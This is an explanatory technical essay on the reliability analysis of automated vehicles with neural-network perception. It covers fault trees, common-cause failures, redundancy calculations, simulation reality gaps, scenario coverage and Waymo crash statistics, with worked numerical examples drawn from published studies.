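A basic event in a fault tree either occurs or does not. This suits a power supply, which either works or has failed, but a neural network can be wrong by different amounts. It may place a pedestrian half a metre or three metres too far away, or detect them a second late. Werling and colleagues consider the reliance on binary variables the key limitation of fault trees for automated cars.

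An analyst can set a threshold, for example by counting every distance error above one metre as a failure, but then the tree leaves out small errors that add up. Suppose a car keeps a safety margin of one metre. The network places a pedestrian 0.8 metres too far away, and the brakes need 0.8 metres more than planned. Neither error counts as a failure, but together they exceed the margin by 0.6 metres. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² then hits the pedestrian at √(2 × 7 × 0.6) = 2.9 metres per second, or about 10 km/h.

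The usual formula for a basic event also assumes that parts fail at random, at a constant rate. Two identical memory chips in identical conditions will fail at different times. But a trained network always gives the same output for the same input, as Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a study of an aircraft warning system. If low sun at a junction makes the network miss a pedestrian, a backup computer running the same network on the same image will miss the pedestrian too.

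A network can still have a failure probability, because its inputs are random even though its response to each of them is not. Pai defines this probability as the share of inputs that the network gets wrong, with each input weighted by how often it occurs:

*p*(failure) = Σ *I*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability of input *x*, and *I*(*x*) is 1 if the network's response to *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right. The result therefore depends on the car's surroundings as well as on the network.

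A fault tree models the inputs to a gate as failing independently unless it includes their shared cause as a separate event. Werling and colleagues give several examples of shared causes that are easy to leave out. Radar and lidar software sometimes both have trouble separating stationary objects from the background, so they may miss the same parked car. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. A car with a fault in its steering control may rely on its brakes to stop safely, but on a slippery road the brakes work badly too.

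Shared training data can have the same effect. If the labels leave out people sitting on the kerb, two networks of different design may both ignore them. Engineers can often keep hardware and software faults from spreading between channels. Werling and colleagues write that, for performance limits, using sensors that work on different principles can reduce the influence of common factors but not eliminate it.

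Finally, a fault tree breaks a system's failure down into failures of its parts. In a pipeline, an analyst can trace a collision to planning, perception or a sensor. In an end-to-end network, the millions of weights have no separate functions that an engineer could name as events. The whole network then becomes one basic event, "the network chooses a dangerous path", whose probability is nearly the same as that of the top event. Engineers have to measure that probability before they can use the tree, so the tree adds no information.

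### When one cause defeats the vote

The detector in which two of three sensors must see the pedestrian shows how much a shared cause can matter. If each sensor misses a pedestrian with probability 2 × 10⁻³ and the sensors fail independently, the vote fails with probability 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each sensor's misses come from a cause that defeats all three at once. This is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures is common to all of them. The shared cause occurs with a probability of 0.05 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴. The remaining misses have a probability of 1.9 × 10⁻³ for each sensor and are independent, so the vote fails with a probability of about

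10⁻⁴ + 3 × (1.9 × 10⁻³)² = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

This is some nine times the independent figure, and the shared cause accounts for nine-tenths of it.

| Share of misses common to all three sensors | Probability that the vote fails | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 83,000 encounters |
| 1% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 32,000 encounters |
| 5% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,000 encounters |
| 20% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,500 encounters |

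Better sensors also help less than they would if their failures were independent. If every sensor becomes ten times as reliable, the failure probability falls a hundredfold with independent failures, but only about elevenfold if 5 per cent of misses are still shared.

A shared condition can make the vote more likely to fail even if it never causes all the sensors to fail at once. Suppose it rains in a tenth of encounters, and each sensor misses 1.1 per cent of pedestrians in rain and 0.1 per cent otherwise. The average miss rate is again 2 × 10⁻³. Even if the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather, the vote fails with a probability of 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, more than three times the probability calculated from the average miss rate. Engineers can correct for this by calculating the probability separately for each kind of weather, as with the day and night miss rates in the hazard analysis.

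It is much harder to measure the effect of causes that nobody has identified. The 5 per cent above is an assumption. Werling and colleagues mention the beta-factor model, but warn that its parameters are difficult to estimate from rare failures. At 5 per cent, a shared miss would occur once in 10,000 encounters, so a test with 1,000 encounters would have a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that shared misses are no more frequent than independent double misses would take about 250,000 encounters without a shared miss. That is more than the 100,000 or so that Werling and colleagues wanted to avoid by assuming independence and testing the sensors separately, so testing that assumption directly would cancel the saving.

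### Weaknesses as basic events

Several researchers have adapted fault trees to include learned components. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Siemens engineer Zeller adds a new kind of basic event called a deficiency, which combines a weakness with the circumstances that trigger it, such as "the network detects dark clothing poorly, and a pedestrian in a dark coat is ahead at dusk". Each component gets its own small tree covering broken parts and deficiencies, and software joins these trees along the connections between the components.

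Zeller tried this on a small rover that measures distances with ultrasonic sensors and detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network. The team looked for combinations of failures and deficiencies that lead to a collision or an unintended stop. This analysis shows where a single weakness is enough to cause a hazard and a safeguard is missing. It doesn't need probabilities, which matters because Zeller reports that no approach for quantifying deficiencies is available yet. The tree contains only the deficiencies that experts have thought of.

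Pai works in the opposite direction, starting from a permitted probability for the top event of the tree and deriving a target for the network. The aircraft system uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs during taxiing and warns the pilots if they approach one. Recommended practice in aviation allows only hardware failures as basic events, but Pai adds insufficient performance of the learned component. In this tree, the component's probability of missing a sign must be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

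The network examines 12 images during the approach, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. A missed sign therefore requires at least 7 missed images. If each image is missed independently with probability *p*, the probability of this is

Σ C(12, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result meets the limit as long as *p* is no greater than about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten thus seems good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

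But successive images of the same sign are very similar, so a network that misses the sign in one image is likely to miss it in the next. Suppose glare hides the sign in one approach out of 100 and the network misses it in all 12 images, while in the other approaches it misses the sign in 9 per cent of images. Its average miss rate per image is still about 10 per cent, but the system misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

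Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and uses the formula only to set requirements, not to verify that the network meets them. Verification has to use realistic sequences and also check the limit for whole signs. Testing that limit directly, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign. The target for single images helps developers judge early whether a network could be good enough, but meeting it does not establish that the system is safe.

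### Sequences of errors

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) addresses this problem by using patterns of errors over time as the events in the tree. The car can compensate for a short gap in detection by braking harder, but not for a long one.

The method starts with a dangerous vehicle behaviour, such as an interruption in braking that lasts long enough to cause a collision. Engineers then work backwards, using a model of the car and the road, to find the least demanding condition on the detector's errors that would produce this behaviour. The condition might be that the detector loses the obstacle for a certain total time during the approach, in one stretch or several. This condition becomes an event in the fault tree, and the engineers can set a limit on how often it may occur.

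The pattern matters in the emergency stop for the half-blocked lane. At 15 metres per second, the car has to request a stop 24.6 metres before the obstacle. Suppose its detector processes ten images per second. If it misses ten images earlier in the approach but detects the obstacle at 24.6 metres, the car stops in time. If it misses ten in a row from that point on, the car travels another 15 metres before it requests a stop. The safety margin covers one metre of this, so the car hits the obstacle at √(2 × 7 × 14) = 14 metres per second, or 50 km/h. An event defined by the number of missed images would treat both cases alike.

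This approach needs a separate model for each scenario. When an exact condition is too complicated to calculate, Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a broader one that includes some harmless sequences, so the tree overestimates the risk. Engineers still have to measure how often each pattern occurs. Long runs of misses are rare and depend on lasting circumstances such as glare, so their frequency is hard to estimate from the miss rate for single images.

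### Two channels for a driverless train

Redundancy is another way to reach a low failure probability with unreliable networks. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, apply it to slow driverless freight trains. Each detection module has two channels, each with its own camera. One channel evaluates its images with a neural network, the other with conventional image-processing software. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does, so unless the voter is faulty, it misses an obstacle only when both channels miss it.

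If each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles independently, a module misses 0.04² = 0.0016 of them. The train has three such modules and brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that an obstacle or degraded sensor data occurs twice a day, which gives

(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ missed obstacles per hour

The limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the design appears to be almost 300 times better than necessary, even though each of its six channels misses one obstacle in 25.

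The result depends on the three modules missing obstacles independently. If 1 per cent of a module's misses had a cause that affected all three modules, the train would miss 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ obstacles per hour, 13 times the limit. To stay within the limit, no more than about one in 1,300 of a module's misses could have such a cause.

Gleirscher and colleagues address some common causes. The channels have separate cameras, computers and power supplies. In fog or snow, at least one channel should detect that its images are unusable and trigger an emergency stop. To find out whether the channels evaluate images similarly, the engineers would use an algorithm to identify the pixels essential for each decision, then test statistically whether the two channels' essential pixels are related. If they are, the engineers would retrain the network or change its structure.

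The calculation requires the channels' misses to be independent, which this test does not measure. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so a relation between them may be a sign of quality. Conversely, one channel could rely on an obstacle's outline and the other on its texture, and both could still fail when a grey obstacle lies on grey gravel. The direct way to check for independence is to count how often both channels miss the same obstacle. With a miss rate of 4 per cent per channel, this is feasible for a single pair. For all three modules together, joint misses should be so rare that a test would hardly ever contain one.

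The proposal also includes a statistical test for obstacles that the network systematically overlooks. Engineers use a mathematical analysis to divide the images that the network classifies as obstacles into classes, within which any image can change gradually into any other without altering the network's output. They then draw random images of obstacles until every class has appeared at least once, and continue until a further, unrecognised type of obstacle would probably have appeared too. The calculation resembles the coupon collector's problem of working out how many packets a collector must buy to get every card in a series.

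Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, develop this test further and give an upper confidence limit for the remaining error. They argue that knowledge of the network's internal structure is essential for showing that the tests have covered all of it. Knowing the network's classes can help engineers see that a test set is too narrow, but it doesn't reduce the number of random images they need to find a rare type of obstacle. If one obstacle in 10,000 is of an overlooked type, they need about 30,000 random images for a 95 per cent chance of drawing one.

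The calculation would not be acceptable under railway standards alone. Gleirscher and colleagues explain that the standard EN 50129 recognises redundancy as a protection against random hardware faults, but not against design faults or imperfect training. They therefore rely on UL 4600, which permits a failure model that includes a trained network's remaining errors.

### Failures that need a dangerous moment

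A missed vehicle is harmless if it is far away. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, therefore replace the tree with a model in which the car moves between states. The car starts in normal traffic. When a hazard arises, the car either perceives it at once or overlooks it and may notice it later. From each of these states, the car can return to normal traffic or have an accident.

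They estimated how often hazards occur from drone recordings of German motorways. They counted a situation as hazardous if two vehicles would collide within five seconds under fairly cautious assumptions about braking and acceleration. At speeds of 100 to 130 km/h, the average interval between hazards was about 18 seconds, and a hazard lasted about 4 seconds. That is about 160 hazards per hour, or almost 1.5 million in 9,100 hours of driving.

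If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, it overlooks about 150 over the 9,100 hours. Popov and colleagues assume that only about one in 10,000 of these misses ends in an accident, which gives an accident probability of almost 2 per cent for the whole period. If the car overlooks five hazards in 10,000, the probability rises to about 8 per cent. The model thus converts a miss rate per hazard into an accident rate, and engineers can also work backwards from an acceptable accident rate to the miss rate that perception must achieve.

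The assumed chance that a hazard ends in an accident matters as much as the miss rate and is harder to measure. When Popov and colleagues also allowed one in a million correctly perceived hazards to end in an accident, the probability of an accident over 9,100 hours rose to about 80 per cent, because there are so many of these hazards.

Their model gives every overlooked hazard the same chance of ending in an accident, however long the car overlooks it. They found that this duration made no visible difference and concluded that engineers need not estimate it precisely, but both follow from that assumption. The conclusion also conflicts with the braking example above, in which one second made the difference between a safe stop and a crash at 50 km/h.

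### A monitor for a network without inner parts

The adaptations so far assume a component that detects objects. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) includes an end-to-end driving network, TransFuser++, without trying to divide it into parts that could fail separately. It adds a safety layer that detects obstacles with lidar and fixed geometric rules, and brakes if the network is about to ignore one. For obstacles that are tall enough for their distance, engineers can prove that the rules will detect them, and can calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop.

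To analyse this design, Bansal and colleagues turn the fault tree into a graph in which a fault passes along each connection with a certain probability. An ordinary tree is the special case in which all these probabilities are 1. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane-detection fault leads to unsafe driving, and *f*₂ the same for an obstacle-detection fault. If both faults are present and there is no safety layer, the probability of unsafe driving is

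*f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂

The safety layer blocks the second path, which leaves *f*₁. But a safety layer that brakes for every obstacle it detects will often brake for objects beside the road. Bansal and colleagues therefore let it use the network's lane detection to decide which obstacles matter. This opens a new path, because a lane-detection fault can now mislead the safety layer, with probability *f*₃. The result is

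*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

For example, if *f*₁ and *f*₃ are 0.5 and *f*₂ is 0.8, the probability of unsafe driving is 0.9 without the safety layer, 0.5 with it, and 0.7 if the layer uses the network's lane detection. The guarantee covers only the case in which obstacle detection fails and lane detection works, and there both versions of the safety layer prevent a collision.

Bansal and colleagues consider lane and obstacle detection independent because neither uses the other's output. This is a weaker condition than statistical independence. Both outputs come from one network that processes the same camera and lidar data, so glare or an unfamiliar road surface could cause errors in both at once, and the guarantee does not cover that case. The analysis also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the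 road.

Within these limits, the design gives an end-to-end network a meaningful place in a fault tree. The network's failure is one event, and a collision also requires the failure of a second component that engineers can analyse with conventional methods.

### A tree and a causal network compared

A causal Bayesian network can represent the shared causes that a fault tree leaves out. Gansch and colleagues compare the two methods on a detector with two sensors, using invented data. Sensor 1 has trouble with small or hidden objects, and sensor 2 with dense traffic and distant objects. The detector normally misses an object only if both sensors do. In the fault tree, these four triggering conditions are independent basic events. In the causal network, arrows show that dense traffic and small size make an object more likely to be hidden.

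The causal network also replaces strict gates with tables of probabilities. The detector misses an object in 95 per cent of cases if both sensors miss it, and in 0.01 per cent if only one does. For each condition, Gansch and colleagues calculate the Birnbaum importance and the risk reduction worth, which here means the factor by which the detector's failure probability falls if the condition never occurs.

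| Triggering condition | Birnbaum importance, tree | Birnbaum importance, causal network | Risk reduction worth, tree | Risk reduction worth, causal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small object | 3.78 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.12 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 | 1.50 |
| Occlusion | 3.36 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.39 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| Dense traffic | 2.94 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ | infinite | 3.59 |
| Distant object | 3.92 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.52 × 10⁻⁴ | infinite | 2.31 |

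The infinite values mean that, according to the tree, the detector would never miss an object if traffic were never dense. In the tree, sensor 2 fails only in dense traffic, and the detector fails only if both sensors do. In the causal network, sensor 2 still misses about 0.3 per cent of objects in light traffic. This difference has little to do with causality, and an analyst could remove it by adding a basic event to the tree for misses with no known trigger.

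Occlusion moves from third to first in importance because of a shared cause, dense traffic, which hides more objects and also makes sensor 2 perform worse. But part of occlusion's higher importance figure is only correlation. If engineers could keep every object in full view, the detector's miss rate would fall by a factor of 1.97. Comparing the overall miss rate with the rate for objects that happen to be in full view suggests a factor of 2.49, because those objects also tend to appear in lighter traffic. An analyst who builds a causal network but keeps the old importance measures can therefore still choose the wrong remedy, as Gansch and colleagues warn.

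The causal network can also show how a condition leads to a miss. Dense traffic makes a miss almost ten times as likely as light traffic does. Of this increase, 82 per cent comes from its direct effect on sensor 2 and only 2 per cent from the objects it hides from sensor 1. The rest arises when both effects occur together. Engineers should therefore start by improving how sensor 2 performs in dense traffic.

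In this example, the shared cause barely changes the overall failure probability. With the probabilities that Gansch and colleagues give, both sensors miss the same object with a probability of 1.93 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying their separate miss rates gives 1.83 × 10⁻⁴, about 5 per cent too low, because traffic density affects sensor 1 only slightly. A fault tree's total can be nearly right or wrong by a factor of nine, depending on how strongly the shared causes act on each channel, and engineers cannot read this from the tree.

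Analysts can build such a network from an existing fault tree. In *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai (2025) constructs a fault tree for object detection failures and converts each gate into a table of probabilities, which experts can then refine. Dai identifies occlusion and adverse weather as the main contributors to detection failures, with posterior probabilities of 58.72 and 45.76 per cent. These figures mean little without knowing how common each condition is among all objects. In the data of Gansch and colleagues, 55 per cent of objects are at least partly hidden, so if occlusion were present in 59 per cent of failures there, it would be only slightly more common than among all objects.

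### What the tree is still good for

Fault trees can still be useful for a car with learned components. Computers, power supplies and actuators fail much as the method assumes, and Gansch and colleagues accept that a tree is usually adequate for a well-defined system architecture. The complex dependencies arise mostly in the car's surroundings. Werling and colleagues note that fault trees can often represent parts of a larger Bayesian network, so engineers can keep the tree for the hardware and connect it to a model of traffic and weather. However, Popov and colleagues expect hardware errors to matter less than all other sources of error, such as a badly trained perception network.

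Trees are also still useful for early estimates. Shared causes usually make a redundant design worse, so if a design exceeds its failure limit even when its channels are assumed to fail independently, engineers can reject it without knowing how strongly the channels depend on one another. In the half-blocked lane example, the car may fail to react in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, but the vote among three independent sensors fails in 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, 22 times the limit. Even the more optimistic estimate from the raw test results is four times the limit. If the estimate had been below the limit, the engineers would still have had to find out what the sensors' misses had in common.

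## When do simulation results hold for a learned component on the road?

A simulation can include shared causes that a fault tree leaves out, such as rain that shortens every sensor's detection distance. But the result holds on the road only if the simulated rain affects the neural network as real rain does.

Engineers can fairly easily make simulation results hold for a braking rule, which uses two numbers, the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle. A simulated distance of 20 metres has the same effect on the rule as a measured one, so they mainly have to check that the virtual car slows down like the real one. A pedestrian detector, however, processes whole images. In a rendered image, the asphalt may be too even and the edges too sharp, and the grain of a real camera may be missing. People ignore such details, but a network may have learned to rely on them. It may then miss a virtual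 pedestrian that it would have detected on the street, or detect one only because the background is unusually clean.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between something obtained in simulation, such as an image or a manoeuvre, and its real counterpart. If the simulator is easier than reality, it hides failures and gives engineers false confidence. It can also produce failures that do not happen on the road, and engineers then waste time on these false alarms.

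### Measuring the gap

Engineers need pairs of simulated and real tests to measure the gap between simulation and the road. They can photograph an obstacle at a known distance, rebuild the scene in the simulator and compare the two images. They can also run the detector on such pairs and count how often it finds the obstacle in only one image. Or they can drive the same route in simulation and on the road, then compare the paths and the failures. Even if the images match closely, the car may behave differently, because the network may react to small remaining differences.

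Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, made such comparisons with a small model car on indoor tracks. They tested two driving systems. One, an end-to-end network trained on 50 laps in one of the rooms, steered from camera images. The other, a modular system, found obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them with conventional software.

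Each system drove in the real world, in a simulator, and in two mixtures of both. In one mixture, the real car moved on the real track but its driving system received simulated sensor data. In the other, the driving system received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

| System and track | Real world | Simulator | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, real sensor data with virtual obstacles |
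|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, difficult layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, difficult layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

The simulator overestimated the end-to-end network's risk of failure on the difficult layout and underestimated it in the unfamiliar room, so no fixed safety margin would have corrected both errors.

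The tests that mixed real and simulated parts help trace the failures to perception. On the difficult layout, giving the network a real car changed nothing as long as the images were simulated, but all the failures disappeared once the images were mostly real. The modular system's failures also came from perception. When the experimenters gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The typical distance between its simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

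The samples are small. If the simulator and the real world had the same failure rate, a split as extreme as five failures to none would occur about once in 126 experiments, but one as extreme as four to none, with eight runs in each setting, would occur about once in 13. Results from a model car in a laboratory are also weak evidence of how large the gap is for a full-size car with better sensors and a better simulator.

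The same experiments show that a simulator can be accurate in one respect and poor in a closely related one. The virtual car's turning circle was 14 per cent too tight to the right and 45 per cent too tight to the left. The experimenters suspect that someone adjusted the virtual car using only right turns.

Many researchers try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, but fewer measure its effects on the whole car. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018. About three-quarters proposed a way to reduce the gap, and 94 per cent reported some form of measurement or validation. But only 61 used more than one kind of measure (sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). A study that shows only that its images are more realistic does not establish whether the car would pass and fail the same tests in simulation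 as in reality.

### Replaying recordings

The simplest way to avoid artificial images is to record sensor data on a real drive and feed them to new versions of the software. Annotators can mark the pedestrians once, and the same labels can be reused for every later version.

But a recording cannot react to the car. Suppose the original car passed a parked van at 10 metres per second, and the new software would slow down to 5. After two seconds, the recording shows the street from a point 10 metres ahead of where the car would be. The recording also cannot show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time if the new software had braked hard.

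Replay is therefore suitable for measuring what a detector misses along a path that some car has already driven, but it is much weaker evidence of how well a system drives. The networks that learned to copy their own past actions drove badly even though they did well on recordings. Lambertenghi and colleagues also review earlier work in which, in some cases, tests on fixed data and tests with a moving car gave different results about which inputs cause failures.

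### Injecting errors instead of images

Engineers can also skip the images and introduce errors into the simulator's own list of objects before it reaches the planner. A program may delete a pedestrian, shift a lorry by a metre or report everything half a second late. A perception error model is a statistical description of how often such errors occur and how large they are.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* to find which errors are most dangerous. Their simulated cars crossed a junction without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across their path. The cars made 8,695 crossings with correct perception and 9,661 with one of six kinds of error.

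| Injected error | Significant increase in the odds of a collision |
|---|---|
| An object is missing | Yes |
| Part of the surroundings is invisible | Yes |
| Objects appear in the wrong direction | Yes |
| An object appears that does not exist | Yes |
| Information arrives late | Yes |
| Objects are displaced in a straight line | No, but the cars came closer to other vehicles |

The comparison does not depend on which sensors or networks a car uses, since many defects can delete the same vehicle from the list. But it covers only one type of junction, and the ranking depends on the size of the errors the experimenters choose to inject. A displacement of five metres would presumably cause more collisions than one of 50 centimetres.

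These runs also show only what happens once an error has occurred. To estimate the risk, engineers need the frequency of the error too, and that has to come from real tests of the network. If perception loses a vehicle in one crossing out of 100,000, and 5 per cent of those crossings end in a collision, the risk is 10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per crossing.

A simulation's result depends on which causes of perception error its error model includes. Nascimento and colleagues point out that some earlier models start from the objects actually present and calculate how perception might distort them. Such a model can omit a real pedestrian but may be unable to add one who isn't there, so a simulation that uses it will underestimate needless braking. Other researchers have trained models on data from production systems to reproduce how errors persist from one moment to the next.

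Werling and colleagues treat about half of the variation in one sensor's detection distance as random noise in their model of the half-blocked lane. If part of that variation came from something that affects all three sensors, such as the colour and material of the stopped vehicle, the sensors would fail together more often than the simulation predicts.

An error model can also become invalid when the car behaves in a new way. Under hard braking, the front of the car dips and the camera points further down. Error rates from calm driving may not apply just when the simulation needs them. Retraining the network can make the error model outdated too, because the new version will make different errors.

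### Rebuilding and inventing the scene

Neural rendering is meant to combine the realism of recordings with the flexibility of a simulator. A program uses the images and lidar data from one drive to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions, then calculates what the sensors would have recorded from other positions. The simulated car can therefore brake or change lanes, and the images change to match its movement. Examples in the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues include LiDARsim, which builds artificial lidar data from reconstructed streets and vehicles, and VISTA 2.0, which generates sensor data from real drives and whose developers also ran tests on a full-size car.

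The reconstruction is most accurate near the recorded path. If the original car's sensors never recorded the far side of a parked van, the program has to fill in what is there when the virtual car moves into the next lane. Emergency manoeuvres take the car furthest from the recorded path, so these tests depend most on filled-in detail. The simulation also needs a model of how other road users react, because reconstructing their appearance does not provide one.

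A generative world model is a network trained on many drives to predict the next sensor readings from the readings so far and the car's actions. It can simulate a street without a recording of that particular street. Engineers can use it to generate a snowstorm on a street that the fleet has seen only in summer. Waymo, the British company Wayve and the chipmaker Nvidia have all developed such models.

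This means testing one learned system inside another, and one objection is that the argument becomes circular. If nobody can explain how the driving network reacts to an image, it seems odd to rely on images from a second network that nobody can explain either.

The objection is too strong as it stands, because engineers do not need to understand a measuring instrument completely if they can check its readings against something else. They could trust a world model in the same way if the driving network passed and failed the same tests in the generated world as in the real one. Lambertenghi and colleagues insist on distinguishing real data that help to build a simulator from real data that test it. Even if a world model has learned from millions of kilometres of real driving, its output is synthetic, and its training data cannot also serve as an independent check.

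Shared training data are a more serious problem, because a gap in the data acts as a common cause that weakens both the driving network and the simulation used to test it. Where one pedestrian in 500 carries an umbrella, the network that misses half of all pedestrians with umbrellas misses one pedestrian in 1,000. Suppose the world model learned from the same mostly dry recordings and gives an umbrella to only one pedestrian in 5,000. In the generated city, the driving network will miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and look ten times as safe as it is.

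A world model may also violate physics. If a generated pedestrian walks behind a van and never reappears, the test may count a failure when the car drives on, even though the car did nothing wrong.

If a simulator reproduced all of 29 real failures, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that it reproduces at least 90 per cent of failures of that kind, because a simulator that reproduced fewer would have less than a 5 per cent chance of reproducing all 29 (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). They would also need to test it on real successes to see how often it produces false alarms. These checks are practical for failures that a crew can stage on a test track, but developers want world models mainly for events that are too rare or too dangerous to stage. For those events, they have to assume that the simulator matches reality equally well. Scores for visual realism cannot justify that assumption, because they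 only compare images and don't measure how the driving network reacts to them.

### What a catalogue of scenarios leaves out

Even a perfectly realistic simulator can run only the scenarios selected for it. Coverage is how much of the possible range of scenarios the tests include. Engineers can measure it in several ways, which can give very different results for the same tests.

A scenario with ten parameters and ten values for each has ten billion possible tests. Fewer than 200 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, such as every height of the sun with every walking speed. An engineer could then report 100 per cent coverage of pairs, even though 200 tests include at most a fifth of the 1,000 combinations of values for any three parameters. If the network fails only when a pedestrian in a dark coat crosses a wet road in low sun, the tests may well miss that failure.

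Even simulating all ten billion combinations would not reveal unknown triggering conditions for which the catalogue has no parameter. For example, the pedestrian might be carrying a mirror, or the network might react to a pattern on the road surface.

The probability that the next observation will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations (the Good–Turing estimate). If a fleet records 10,000 encounters with pedestrians and 40 types of encounter appear only once, about 40/10,000 = 0.4 per cent of future encounters will be of a type not in the catalogue. A car with one encounter every hour would meet a new type about every 250 hours.

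That estimate helps a manufacturer decide whether to keep collecting data. It assumes that future streets resemble the recorded ones, and it depends on how people sort the encounters into types. If two encounters look the same to an engineer but differ for the network, the estimate doesn't account for the difference.

### Searching for the cause of a failure

Developers can also work backwards, from a network's known failures to the circumstances that explain them. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events...*, use a simulator to do this automatically. Their method, SEDE, begins with real images that the network got wrong:

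1. For each image, a program calculates how much each neuron contributed to the wrong output. It groups images with similar patterns, on the assumption that they share a cause.
2. A search algorithm adjusts the simulator's settings until it produces varied images that belong to the same group.
3. Two further searches look for images in the group that the network gets wrong and for similar images that it gets right.
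4. Another program compares the settings behind the failures and the successes, and writes a rule that separates them.

A rule might be that the network misjudges where a driver is looking when the head is turned more than 60 degrees and the light comes from an angle above 45 degrees. Engineers can understand such a rule, estimate how often the condition occurs and generate more training images of it.

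The successful images in the third step help separate causes from coincidences. A search might happen to produce only blue-eyed faces, although eye colour has no effect on the network. If the simulator can also produce blue-eyed faces that the network handles correctly, the rule will leave out eye colour.

Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on networks that monitor the driver by estimating head position and facial features. The networks' accuracy dropped by up to 80 per cent under the conditions that the rules described. Retraining with images generated from the rules improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. The search would be considerably harder for a pedestrian detector, because a street has many more objects and circumstances than a view of a driver's face.

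The method starts from real failures, which protects it against false alarms because every group contains mistakes the network made. But its rules can use only the simulator's settings. If a dirty lens caused the failures and the simulator has no setting for dirt, the method will either find no rule or find one based on something that only tends to occur with a dirty lens.

### What regulators ask of a simulator

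The UN's New Assessment/Test Method combines simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit and monitoring after release. Its guidelines call for a credibility assessment to help regulators decide whether to accept simulation results. The assessment covers five properties: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether the people using it are qualified and follow a controlled process, and whether it suits the particular purpose. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles use the same five properties.

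This approach sensibly ties credibility to a purpose, since a simulator can be good enough to test braking distances but useless for testing a camera network. But neither document could set one level of accuracy for all purposes, so the assessment depends heavily on which comparisons a manufacturer presents.

The model-car experiments show how a poor choice of test scenes can mislead. On an easy layout with clearly visible obstacles, both driving systems completed all their runs, in the simulator and in reality. An assessor who checked the simulator only on that layout would have found that simulated and real pass/fail results agreed perfectly. But on the difficult layout, the end-to-end network failed every simulated run and no real one. Validation tests for a learned component therefore need to include scenes where it really fails, or comes close to failing.

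### The record on the road

For one fleet, there is now enough driving to compare with human crash rates directly. On 24 September 2026, Waymo released data on 271.3 million miles without a human driver, covering Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to the end of June. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page compares its crashes with police records of human driving in the same areas, without motorways:

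| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These percentages correspond to about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected from the benchmark, and 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with 58 expected. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79 to 85 per cent for injury crashes and 85 to 99 per cent for crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

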